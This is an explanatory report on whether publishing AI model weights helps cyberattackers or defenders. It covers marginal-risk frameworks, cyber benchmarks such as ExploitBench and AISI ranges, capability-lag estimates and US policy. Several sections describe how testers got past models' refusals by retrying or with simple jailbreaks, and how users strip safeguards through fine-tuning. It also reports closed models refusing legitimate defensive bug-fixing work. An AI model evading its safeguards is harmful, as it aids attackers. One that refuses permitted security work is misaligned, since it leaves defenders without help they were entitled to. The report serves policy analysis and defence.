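# Open-weight AI models and cyberattacks: permanent help to attackers or a tool for defenders

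## What releasing a model's weights means, and what cannot be undone

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to input. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and users reach it only through a service such as a chat website. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed. Several of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

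Publishing a model's weights has become a security question as models have gotten better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Critics argue that each release permanently helps attackers, while supporters argue that it gives defenders a tool they cannot get elsewhere.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. These omissions matter little for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and alter the model.

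### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability to do something the software should not allow. Some exploits only crash a program, while the most severe achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. A patch is a correction to the software, and it protects only the machines where it is installed. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed.

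Attackers and defenders both start by finding flaws, and defenders may write exploits too, to learn how serious the flaws are. In 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders its closed model Claude Mythos Preview, an arrangement known as gated access. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An attacker who had found those flaws first could have used them.

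Patches also help both defenders and attackers, because a patch that fixes a flaw shows where it was. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a vulnerable version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, together with the patch that fixes the flaw. The model then has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Attackers can do the same with a newly released patch and use the exploit against people who have not yet updated.

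### How open models differ from closed ones

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that are the usual starting point for comparing the two kinds of release. Each property can help defenders as well as attackers, or at least has a drawback that depends on who holds the model.

- Broader access. Developers can set conditions on who may download a model, but they struggle to enforce them. Expertise and computing costs still keep some people out.
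- Greater customisation. Users can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. A security team can adapt it to its own software, and an attacker can train away its refusals.
- Local use. A bank or hospital can run the model on its own hardware and check confidential code without sending it to another company. Attackers get the same privacy.
- No recall. The developer can ask websites to stop offering the weights, but existing copies stay where they are and their owners can pass them on.
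- No monitoring. The developer does not see what users ask the model to do, so it cannot spot an attack in progress or ban the person behind it.

The last point has an exception, because large models need expensive hardware and many users rent it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, for example, ran one Chinese model on cloud servers with data-centre chips. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies that specialise in hosting models know which ones they run and could work with developers on some monitoring. This monitoring would not cover attackers who use their own or stolen computing power.

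### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People who call a release irreversible may mean that nobody can recall the copies. They may mean that nobody can restore safeguards, such as trained refusals, once a user has removed them, because the developer can publish a safer version but cannot replace the copy on someone else's disk. Or they may mean that nobody can undo the harm. Nobody can make stolen medical records private again, although a company with good backups can often rebuild machines that an attacker has locked.

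A released model cannot be recalled, but the help it gives attackers can shrink over time. Suppose an attacker downloads a model in 2026, strips out its safeguards, and in 2028 tries it first on a web browser that updates itself every few weeks. The copy still works as well as it ever did, and its safeguards are still gone. But the browser's makers have had two years to search the code with the same model and with better ones, and they have probably fixed much of what the 2026 model could find. The old model alone is therefore less useful against the browser than it was. Some danger remains, because new code brings new flaws, slower users are exposed until they install each patch, and the attacker can retrain the model or connect it to newer tools.

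The attacker then turns to an industrial controller that nobody has updated since 2026. Any flaw that the model could exploit in 2026 is still there, and researchers may have published more since. Better tools for finding flaws do not help an owner who cannot or will not install a fix. The model remains as dangerous to the controller as on the day of its release until someone replaces the device or disconnects it from the network.

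So copies of the weights remain in both cases, but the threat persists mainly where the target stays the same. Whether the harm can be undone depends on what the attacker does after getting in, and hardly at all on how they obtained the model. An exploit written with a closed model's help also keeps working after the developer closes the attacker's account.

### The argument for permanent proliferation

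The UK's AI Security Institute puts the critics' conclusion in a few words. Publishing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Copies of a released model persist, whatever its developer later decides.
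2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards.
3. Nobody can reliably monitor how holders use the model.
4. The model adds to what attackers could already do.
5. Defenders cannot adapt in time to cancel out that addition.

If all five premises are true, each release leaves attackers permanently better off. Premises 1 to 3 concern the release itself and hold, more or less, for every open-weight model, even one that could not hack anything, so they cannot by themselves show that a release is dangerous. Premises 4 and 5 are empirical, and whether they are true can change from model to model and year to year. Premise 4 is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow.

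Much of the public argument goes straight from the first three premises to the conclusion. Defenders of open release sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat doubts about the added risk as doubts about permanence, even though a release can be irrevocable and still add little risk.

### How well the safeguards hold before anyone removes them

Premise 2 would matter less if the safeguards that come with open-weight models were hard to get around. Government testers have checked several of them. The most detailed results are in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model released in June 2026.

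CAISI ran two kinds of test on GLM-5.2. In the first, it sent the model 30 requests for help with attacks, such as writing malicious code or evading defences, each clearly stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. In the second, CAISI gave the model 10 ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 turns for each, and the model never refused.

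In tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This probably differs from CAISI's first result because the two groups asked for different things. CAISI wrote its 30 requests to sound malicious because many cyber tasks also have legitimate uses. SaferAI ran a cyber benchmark, and benchmark tasks usually ask for technical work without stating a malicious purpose. If this explanation is right, SaferAI's result matches what CAISI saw on the exploit tasks.

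The exploit tasks are more useful than the 30 requests for judging real misuse, even though there were only 10 of them and all concerned one browser engine. Attackers have no reason to declare a malicious purpose, so a model that refuses only when the user declares one will stop careless people but few others.

Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. But defenders who need the same technical work may run into the same refusals, which is one reason some security teams want open models.

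The safeguards on other open-weight models have worked no better. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

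Z.ai gave its next model, GLM-5.3, more safeguards. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that the company added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also set up tiered access for selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Even so, in simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this finding, but the finding is consistent with what the two government institutes found for other open-weight models.

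Z.ai also cannot engineer its screening and monitoring to cover downloaded copies, because they run on the company's servers and are not part of the model. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not these other safeguards. For this reason, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding any filters, as someone hosting it privately would have it.

Users can also remove the refusals. CAISI did not test any version altered in this way, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. An attacker may not have to alter the model themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of versions with the guardrails deliberately removed are already on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Premise 2 therefore seems to hold for current models, whatever their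 refusal rates at release.

### Closed models leak too

Supporters of open release reply that critics are comparing open models with an ideal, since people misuse closed models too. Some evade the safeguards with jailbreaks, and others can hide their identity by buying access through a reseller. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models, which can weaken refusals much as it does in open models.

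The reply weakens premise 4, because an open release adds less if attackers can already get the same help from a poorly guarded closed model. It does not affect premises 1 to 3, because the developer of a closed model can still act after discovering the misuse. The developer can fix the jailbreak for every user at once, ban the reseller's accounts, or withdraw the model. How much these measures help depends on whether and how soon the developer notices the misuse, since an attacker who needs only one afternoon of access may finish first.

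### Can safeguards survive modification?

The most direct answer to premise 2 would be a safeguard that survives changes to the weights. Özcan and colleagues discuss two approaches. Tamper-resistant designs are meant to make harmful retraining fail or become too expensive. Machine unlearning is meant to erase selected dangerous knowledge, so that removing the model's refusals would reveal nothing useful. Other researchers have criticised these methods for damaging useful abilities or for failing against determined users. Özcan and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss them, but they identify no design that escapes both criticisms. In *Beyond the Binary*, they also cite evidence that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken safety training while fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose. A durable safeguard would also have to withstand this kind of fine-tuning.

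Cybersecurity is probably one of the hardest areas for unlearning, which is most promising where the dangerous knowledge is separate from everything else. Developers could remove a model's knowledge of how to make a particular pathogen without making it worse at accounting. But a programmer who fixes a memory error has to understand how the program mishandles memory, and that understanding is a large part of what an attacker needs. Z.ai said that it designed GLM-5.3's safeguards to distinguish harmful activity from bug fixing, teaching and authorised security testing. Often the difference is whether the system's owner has given permission, which no change to the weights can determine.

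A narrower and perhaps more realistic target is the ability to turn a known flaw into full control of a machine. Ordinary programming seldom requires this ability, and general skill does not guarantee it. Kimi K3, for example, reached arbitrary code execution on none of its 41 ExploitBench tasks. A developer could leave out training that builds this skill. Z.ai instead trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, Axios reports. Leaving the training out would also make the model less useful to defenders who use exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, and an attacker with enough money and expertise could try to add the skill back.

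OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, for extra safety testing. To test what attackers could do with the model, it deliberately fine-tuned gpt-oss to carry out malicious tasks. It published the weights after concluding that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions without guardrails have appeared since. OpenAI justified the release by comparing gpt-oss with existing models, so its case did not depend on the safeguards surviving. Özcan and colleagues object that this baseline keeps changing, and that OpenAI judged it by its own rules and without outside oversight.

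## Marginal risk: what a release adds to what attackers already have

OpenAI was estimating marginal risk, the subject of premise 4, when it compared gpt-oss with models already available. Kapoor and colleagues made this idea central to the 2024 debate. They count only deliberate misuse and include older technology, such as web search, in the comparison. For example, an open model that writes scam emails adds little risk if scammers can already copy good ones from the internet.

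Any estimate of marginal risk needs a baseline, meaning what the world would be like without the release. Much of the disagreement about open weights comes from people using different baselines.

### The six steps and the 2024 cyber case

Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment of marginal risk into six steps and apply them to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search for flaws.

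1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, and how. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to groups backed by a state.
2. Describe the existing risk. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Skilled attackers also automated their searches long before language models. They use fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing break-ins.
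3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software first. They also pay outsiders who report flaws, and they layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attackers who had successfully automated this work with open models. They also doubted that developers of closed models would reliably spot misuse, because searching for flaws is often legitimate.
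5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Researchers had already used language models to improve a popular fuzzing tool. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do, which helps them analyse warning signs quickly.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded that the marginal risk for cyberattacks was low. Some of the people who wrote it worked at Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or distribute open models, but the same framework led them to find a considerable marginal risk, with documented victims, for sexual images altered without the subject's consent.

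The evidence in step 4 is the weakest part of the cyber case, because attackers could have used downloaded models without anyone finding out. The conclusion also covers only the search for flaws. Kapoor and colleagues say that writing malware needs its own analysis, and turning flaws into exploits presumably does too.

Their conclusion depends on three assumptions: that defenders will keep better access to the best detection tools, that they will invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence will not change dramatically as models improve.

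Kapoor and colleagues also admit that the framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or consider what would be lost by withholding the model. A release that slightly helps attackers may be worthwhile if it also lets thousands of hospitals repair their software, but a mistake if it helps nobody else. The framework also leaves out risks nobody has thought of yet. It can show where developers and other companies need to act together, but it cannot make them do so.

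### NTIA's findings in July 2024

The US government adopted the same approach five months later. President Biden had asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights, and its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than with closed models, greater than with other technology (including smaller AI models), and greater than with the open models already released.

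NTIA found the marginal risk for cyberattacks "unclear" and likely to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill. Hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, so open models might only continue the trend. NTIA expected that in the near term open models would help most with phishing and other ways of deceiving people. It also warned that they could lead to more attacks than police can handle.

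NTIA also saw benefits for defence, including customisation, privacy and the chance for security teams to practise against the tools that real attackers may use. It added that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally, which limits how much an open release contributes.

NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the publication of some weights, monitor the risks and prepare to act, or accept and perhaps promote openness. It chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time", because the evidence neither showed that restrictions were justified nor ruled out that they could be later.

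Monitoring works only if it gives enough warning. NTIA uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between when leading closed models gain a capability and when open-weight models match it. Suppose a closed model becomes able to write browser exploits in January and an open-weight model matches it in July. Officials then have six months to test the capability, warn software makers and decide whether to restrict the release of open-weight models that have it. After that they can only block further releases, so restrictions work best before any open-weight model has the capability.

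NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a model's release. It proposed treating closed models as an early warning and setting thresholds in advance, although it said the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) offers one possible threshold. De Gregorio would restrict specific dangerous capabilities, such as consistently producing exploits for critical flaws, and leave the rest of the model open, but concedes that separating those capabilities from the rest is technically hard.

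### One release, four baselines

Suppose a company publishes a model and a criminal gang uses it to attack 100 small businesses. The harm added by the release depends on how many of those attacks the gang could have carried out without the model.

| Situation before the release | Break-ins without the release | Break-ins with it | Added by the release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The gang has only free hacking tools | 15 | 40 | 25 |
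| The gang can also use an equally capable closed model with safeguards | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| The gang already has an equally capable open model | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Nobody anywhere has such a model | 15 | 60 | 45 |

The added risk from the release looks serious when the baseline is free hacking tools. This baseline is appropriate when equally capable closed models exist but only vetted defenders can use them.

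If the gang can reach a closed model, how much the release adds depends on that model's safeguards. In the table, the gang gets some help through jailbreaks and new accounts before the developer shuts it out. If the safeguards were perfect, the gang would have only its free tools, and the release would again add 25 break-ins. The release would add almost none if the safeguards were useless. Kapoor and colleagues make the same point when they warn against assuming that closed releases are safer.

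If an equally capable open model is already available, a new release adds nothing to what attackers can do. It also adds little for defenders, who could already download the other model. A developer who dismisses the risk for this reason cannot also claim the full defensive benefit.

The release does the most damage if nobody has had such a model before. In the other three situations, defenders have had time to search their software with an equally capable model and fix some of the flaws it found. Here they start on the same day as the gang, so the gang gets into 60 businesses instead of 40. Defenders also gain the most from the release in this case, but only after they have found the flaws and installed the fixes.

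A developer deciding alone should probably compare its model with whatever attackers can actually get. A government writing a rule for every developer has to consider what would happen if all of them held back, so one developer's upcoming release doesn't justify allowing another's.

### Small additions and the next developer

Judging each release only against the last one can obscure a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose ten developers publish models in turn, and each model lets the gang break into three more businesses than the one before. Each developer can truthfully say that its release added little, but together they have raised the number of break-ins from 15 to 45. NTIA's third condition can lead to this result because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. NTIA did warn that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another,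 but it gave no method for adding up the increases.

One remedy is to compare each release with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do at the start of 2024, as well as with the moving one. Another is to assess capability directly. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging the risk of Chinese AI by what the systems can do, not only by how far they trail American ones.

The usual reply is that a developer achieves little by withholding a model's weights if another publishes an equally capable model. NTIA partly agreed, noting that the risks would persist if other capable countries did not restrict weights. The reply has become stronger since then. In March 2026, *Two Loops*, published by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, reported that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights.

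David Sacks, who has served as President Trump's adviser on AI, made a version of this argument in July 2026. He wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). He cited one developer who had used Kimi K3 and reported that it fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused the work.

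Sacks was arguing about the safeguards on American models, where his argument is stronger than it would be for publishing weights. A company that loosens a closed model's refusals can tighten them again if attackers take advantage, but if it publishes weights because a rival already has, it cannot take them back when the rival's model turns out to be weaker.

If a rival is still three months from releasing its model, holding back gives defenders three more months to find and fix flaws. Each developer can also point to the next one's plans to justify a release, so all of them may publish models that they would have withheld under a common rule. The argument that rivals will release such models anyway is therefore good against restraint by a single developer when an equally capable model is already available. It is much weaker against an agreement that covers most of the leading developers,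 although nobody has shown that such an agreement is achievable.

### How the 2024 assumptions have aged

Later events have put all three of Kapoor and colleagues' assumptions in doubt. The assumption that defenders keep better access to the best tools now holds for only some defenders. Companies with gated access to the strongest closed models are probably ahead of most attackers. A small company without that access may have to choose between a closed model that refuses security work and the open-weight model that attackers also use.

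President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. Officials evidently did not assume that these organisations would get them unaided. The order also creates a clearinghouse to check reported flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. This bears on the second assumption, about investment, because finding more flaws helps only if somebody pays to fix them.

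The assumption of a stable balance between attack and defence looks the most doubtful. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026), the executive order was a response to models that could find and exploit serious flaws by themselves and at scale. Kapoor and colleagues had assessed much weaker models, and only for their ability to find flaws. The new abilities could still favour defenders, so the 2024 conclusion may hold for today's models, but its original reasoning no longer supports it.

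### US policy since 2024

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office in January 2025, and his administration went further than NTIA in favour of openness. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, includes the heading *Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI* and calls for leading American open models "founded on American values". FedScoop (2025) reported that the plan treats such models as geostrategically valuable because businesses and researchers worldwide could adopt them as standards. The plan lets developers decide whether to publish their models.

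The June 2026 order does not mention open weights, but it added a review for models with advanced cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The review is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for publishing models.

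Officials described the details of the White House framework to AI companies on August 4. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites American press reports that the framework covers only closed US models with the most advanced cyber skills, though open ones might face review later if their abilities jump. These accounts rest on unnamed sources. The White House had not published the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

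The exemption makes some sense if officials follow NTIA's suggestion and use closed models as an early warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. But the framework then also needs somebody to test a capable open model before its developer publishes the weights, because a later review could inform defenders but could not prevent the release. The government can do more after release when a model is closed. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic withdrew two new models in June at the government's request.

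Congress has focused on where open models come from. In September 2026 it advanced a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On November 20 John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of the House committees on China and homeland security, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models.

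A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee treats cyber skill as one of several dangers, alongside commercial dependence on China. The chairs write that users can strip a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also reject the assumption that Chinese models remain safely six months behind in cybersecurity. If they are right, officials have less lead time than NTIA was counting on.

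*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the chairs' 12 recommendations. The chairs want an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, and records of which models a product contains. They also recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

Such a ban could protect the organisations it covers from hidden flaws in the models they run, but attackers can keep downloading Chinese models whatever American contractors use. It could also leave some defenders worse off until there is an American model of similar skill and price. That model might add little to attackers' abilities if it only matched the Chinese ones, but one that surpassed them would need a new assessment.

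## How far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skill

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of skill and an open-weight model matching it. It partly determines how long defenders have to prepare for a new kind of attack. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". Published estimates for 2026 range from four to seven months, but they depend on which skill the testers measured and the date they counted from.

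### What each kind of test measures

- **Short tasks** test single skills. The UK's AISI has a suite of 96, in areas such as reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography. It based its lag estimate on 70 of them, so that it could compare the results with those of older models. The 70 range from 18 that a technical person with little security experience could solve to eight that call for ten years in the field. A model gets five attempts at each.
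- **Exploit development** starts from a known flaw. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and awards credit for 16 capabilities, from making the program crash up to arbitrary code execution. The score is the share of these that the model achieves, so a model can score well above zero without ever taking control of its target.
- **Cyber ranges** are simulated networks in which a model attempts a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover getting in.

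### AISI's estimate in July 2026

AISI compared two open-weight models with older closed ones. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

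AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. A stall on a range is also hard to interpret, since the model may lack the skill for the next step or may just lose track of what it is doing over a long job.

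The models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. AISI warned that GLM-5.2's result did not predict whether open-weight models would make a similar jump.

The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. For tasks V4-Pro can do reliably, an attacker could run it about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. The low price matters less on the range, because 70 failed V4-Pro attempts, which together cost about as much as one Opus attempt, would not amount to a break-in.

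### Putting different tests on one scale

CAISI reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2, although the gap in raw scores looks much wider. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. On a set of capture-the-flag challenges (security puzzles with a hidden answer to recover), it scored 39.3%. GPT-5.5 came first with 70.5%, ahead of Mythos Preview with 65.6%, so the order of the leading models depends on the test.

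To combine such results, CAISI borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales them so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A 400-point lead would turn a 50% chance into about 91%, and a 10% chance into about 53%. On this scale GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, which makes the lag four months. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also placed GLM-5.2 in the range of Opus 4.6, though with lower reliability.

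The method assumes that one number can describe a model's cyber skill, which is doubtful for models that are good at one kind of work and poor at another. CAISI also tested the closed models with their outer safeguards off, to find out the most they could do. The public versions have those safeguards on, so an attacker choosing between GLM-5.2 and a public closed model may find a smaller difference than these scores suggest.

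### Kimi K3 completes an attack without a full exploit

Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, scored 32% on ExploitBench in a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models did so on an average of 20. GLM-5.2 never achieved it either, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

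Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. But it completed the entire attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody gave it initial access.

These results are compatible because the tests require different things. V8 is among the most carefully defended software in the world, while the range's designers built in a path for an attacker to find. An attacker who has bought a stolen password for a neglected office network probably doesn't need a new browser exploit. For organisations with such networks, the complete attack is the more worrying result.

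One success in ten attempts is a rough measurement, however, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Digital Today reported in May that GPT-5.5 had completed the same range in two of ten attempts, but ten attempts are far too few to tell the two models apart. The average number of steps is more informative, as is the record of the best closed models, which finished six or seven times out of ten. As of May, no model had completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system.

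### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, two months after GLM-5.2. In *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model card that accompanies the weights, the company reports three cyber benchmarks:

- On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, up from 77.2% for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6%.
- On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, up from 24.4%. Fable 5 scored 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5%.
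- On ExploitGym, a larger set of 869 exploit tasks, it solved 130 with a six-hour limit, up from 39. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293.

The lead on CyberGym means little because it is smaller than the sampling error, which is about one percentage point for a single run of the 1,507 tasks. It is reasonable to say that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the leading closed models at this task, at least in Z.ai's own test. It remained well behind at turning flaws into exploits, even though it had improved most there.

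Z.ai set out to make GLM-5.3 better at finding flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew faster than the company expected. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) attributes this to training that rewarded the model for exploiting vulnerabilities. It also reports a warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that open-weight models near the state of the art in cyber skill would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The article says the threat may be smaller than such warnings suggest, citing Kimi K3's failure to achieve arbitrary code execution.

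That reply is weak when applied to GLM-5.3, because Kimi K3 scored far lower on the same benchmark. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell competing models, but Z.ai's own figures also point to a large jump.

### Why a short lag can go with a large gap

The lag can be worked out from the ExploitBench scores. Three sets are available, and they overlap only in part.

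| Model | Appeared | CAISI's test | Joint US–UK test | Z.ai's figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 40.7% | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 21.4% | 24% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | – | 32% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | – | – | 54.4% |
| Best closed model listed by Z.ai | by August 2026 | – | – | 78.0% |

In August GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, close to the 57.2% scored by Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. That suggests a lag of about four months. But by August the best closed model had reached 78.0%, about 24 points higher than GLM-5.3.

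Both figures are right because closed models were improving quickly. The best closed score rose about 21 points in four months, or about five a month. At that pace, a 24-point gap is a lag of four to five months. If closed models had gained only two points a month, the same gap would have meant a lag of a year.

The lag and the gap are useful for different decisions. A software maker that wants to know how soon attackers will be able to download a model with today's best cyber skills should look at the lag. A defender who has gated access to the strongest closed model and faces an attacker using the best open-weight one should care more about the gap. In August 2026 that defender still had a much better model than the attacker, but could not expect any particular skill to stay out of the attacker's reach for long.

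The four-month figure is risky because it mixes scores from separate tests. The same GLM-5.2 model scored 21.4% in one test and about 24% in the others. CAISI wrote its own version of the benchmark and ran it with a simple agent program. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and pooled the results of three revisions, crediting the model with any capability that appeared in at least one. Pooling can only raise a score, since if one revision causes a crash and another gains control of memory, the model gets credit for both.

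If GLM-5.3's score fell by the same proportion as GLM-5.2's, it would get roughly 48% in CAISI's test. That is further below Mythos Preview but still above GPT-5.5, which also dates from April. The estimated lag of about four months may therefore be slightly too short, but the different test settings probably don't overturn it. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a similar result from a single tester.

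### Later estimates

In October the research group Epoch AI estimated a longer lag. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber skill, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In May, Epoch's *Open-weight models* had put the lag in general ability at four months. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind in cybersecurity than in other work, although the two estimates were made five months apart.

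Part of the difference from the four-month figure could come from when the lag is measured, because the lag grows until someone releases a better open-weight model. If GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of April, it was four months behind when Z.ai announced it in August and six months behind by October.

The lag looks similar on long attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of multistage attacks. Closed models began to solve scenarios in early 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to do so, which suggests a lag of around half a year. Kimi K3 solved nothing on a harder suite that requires original research on real targets.

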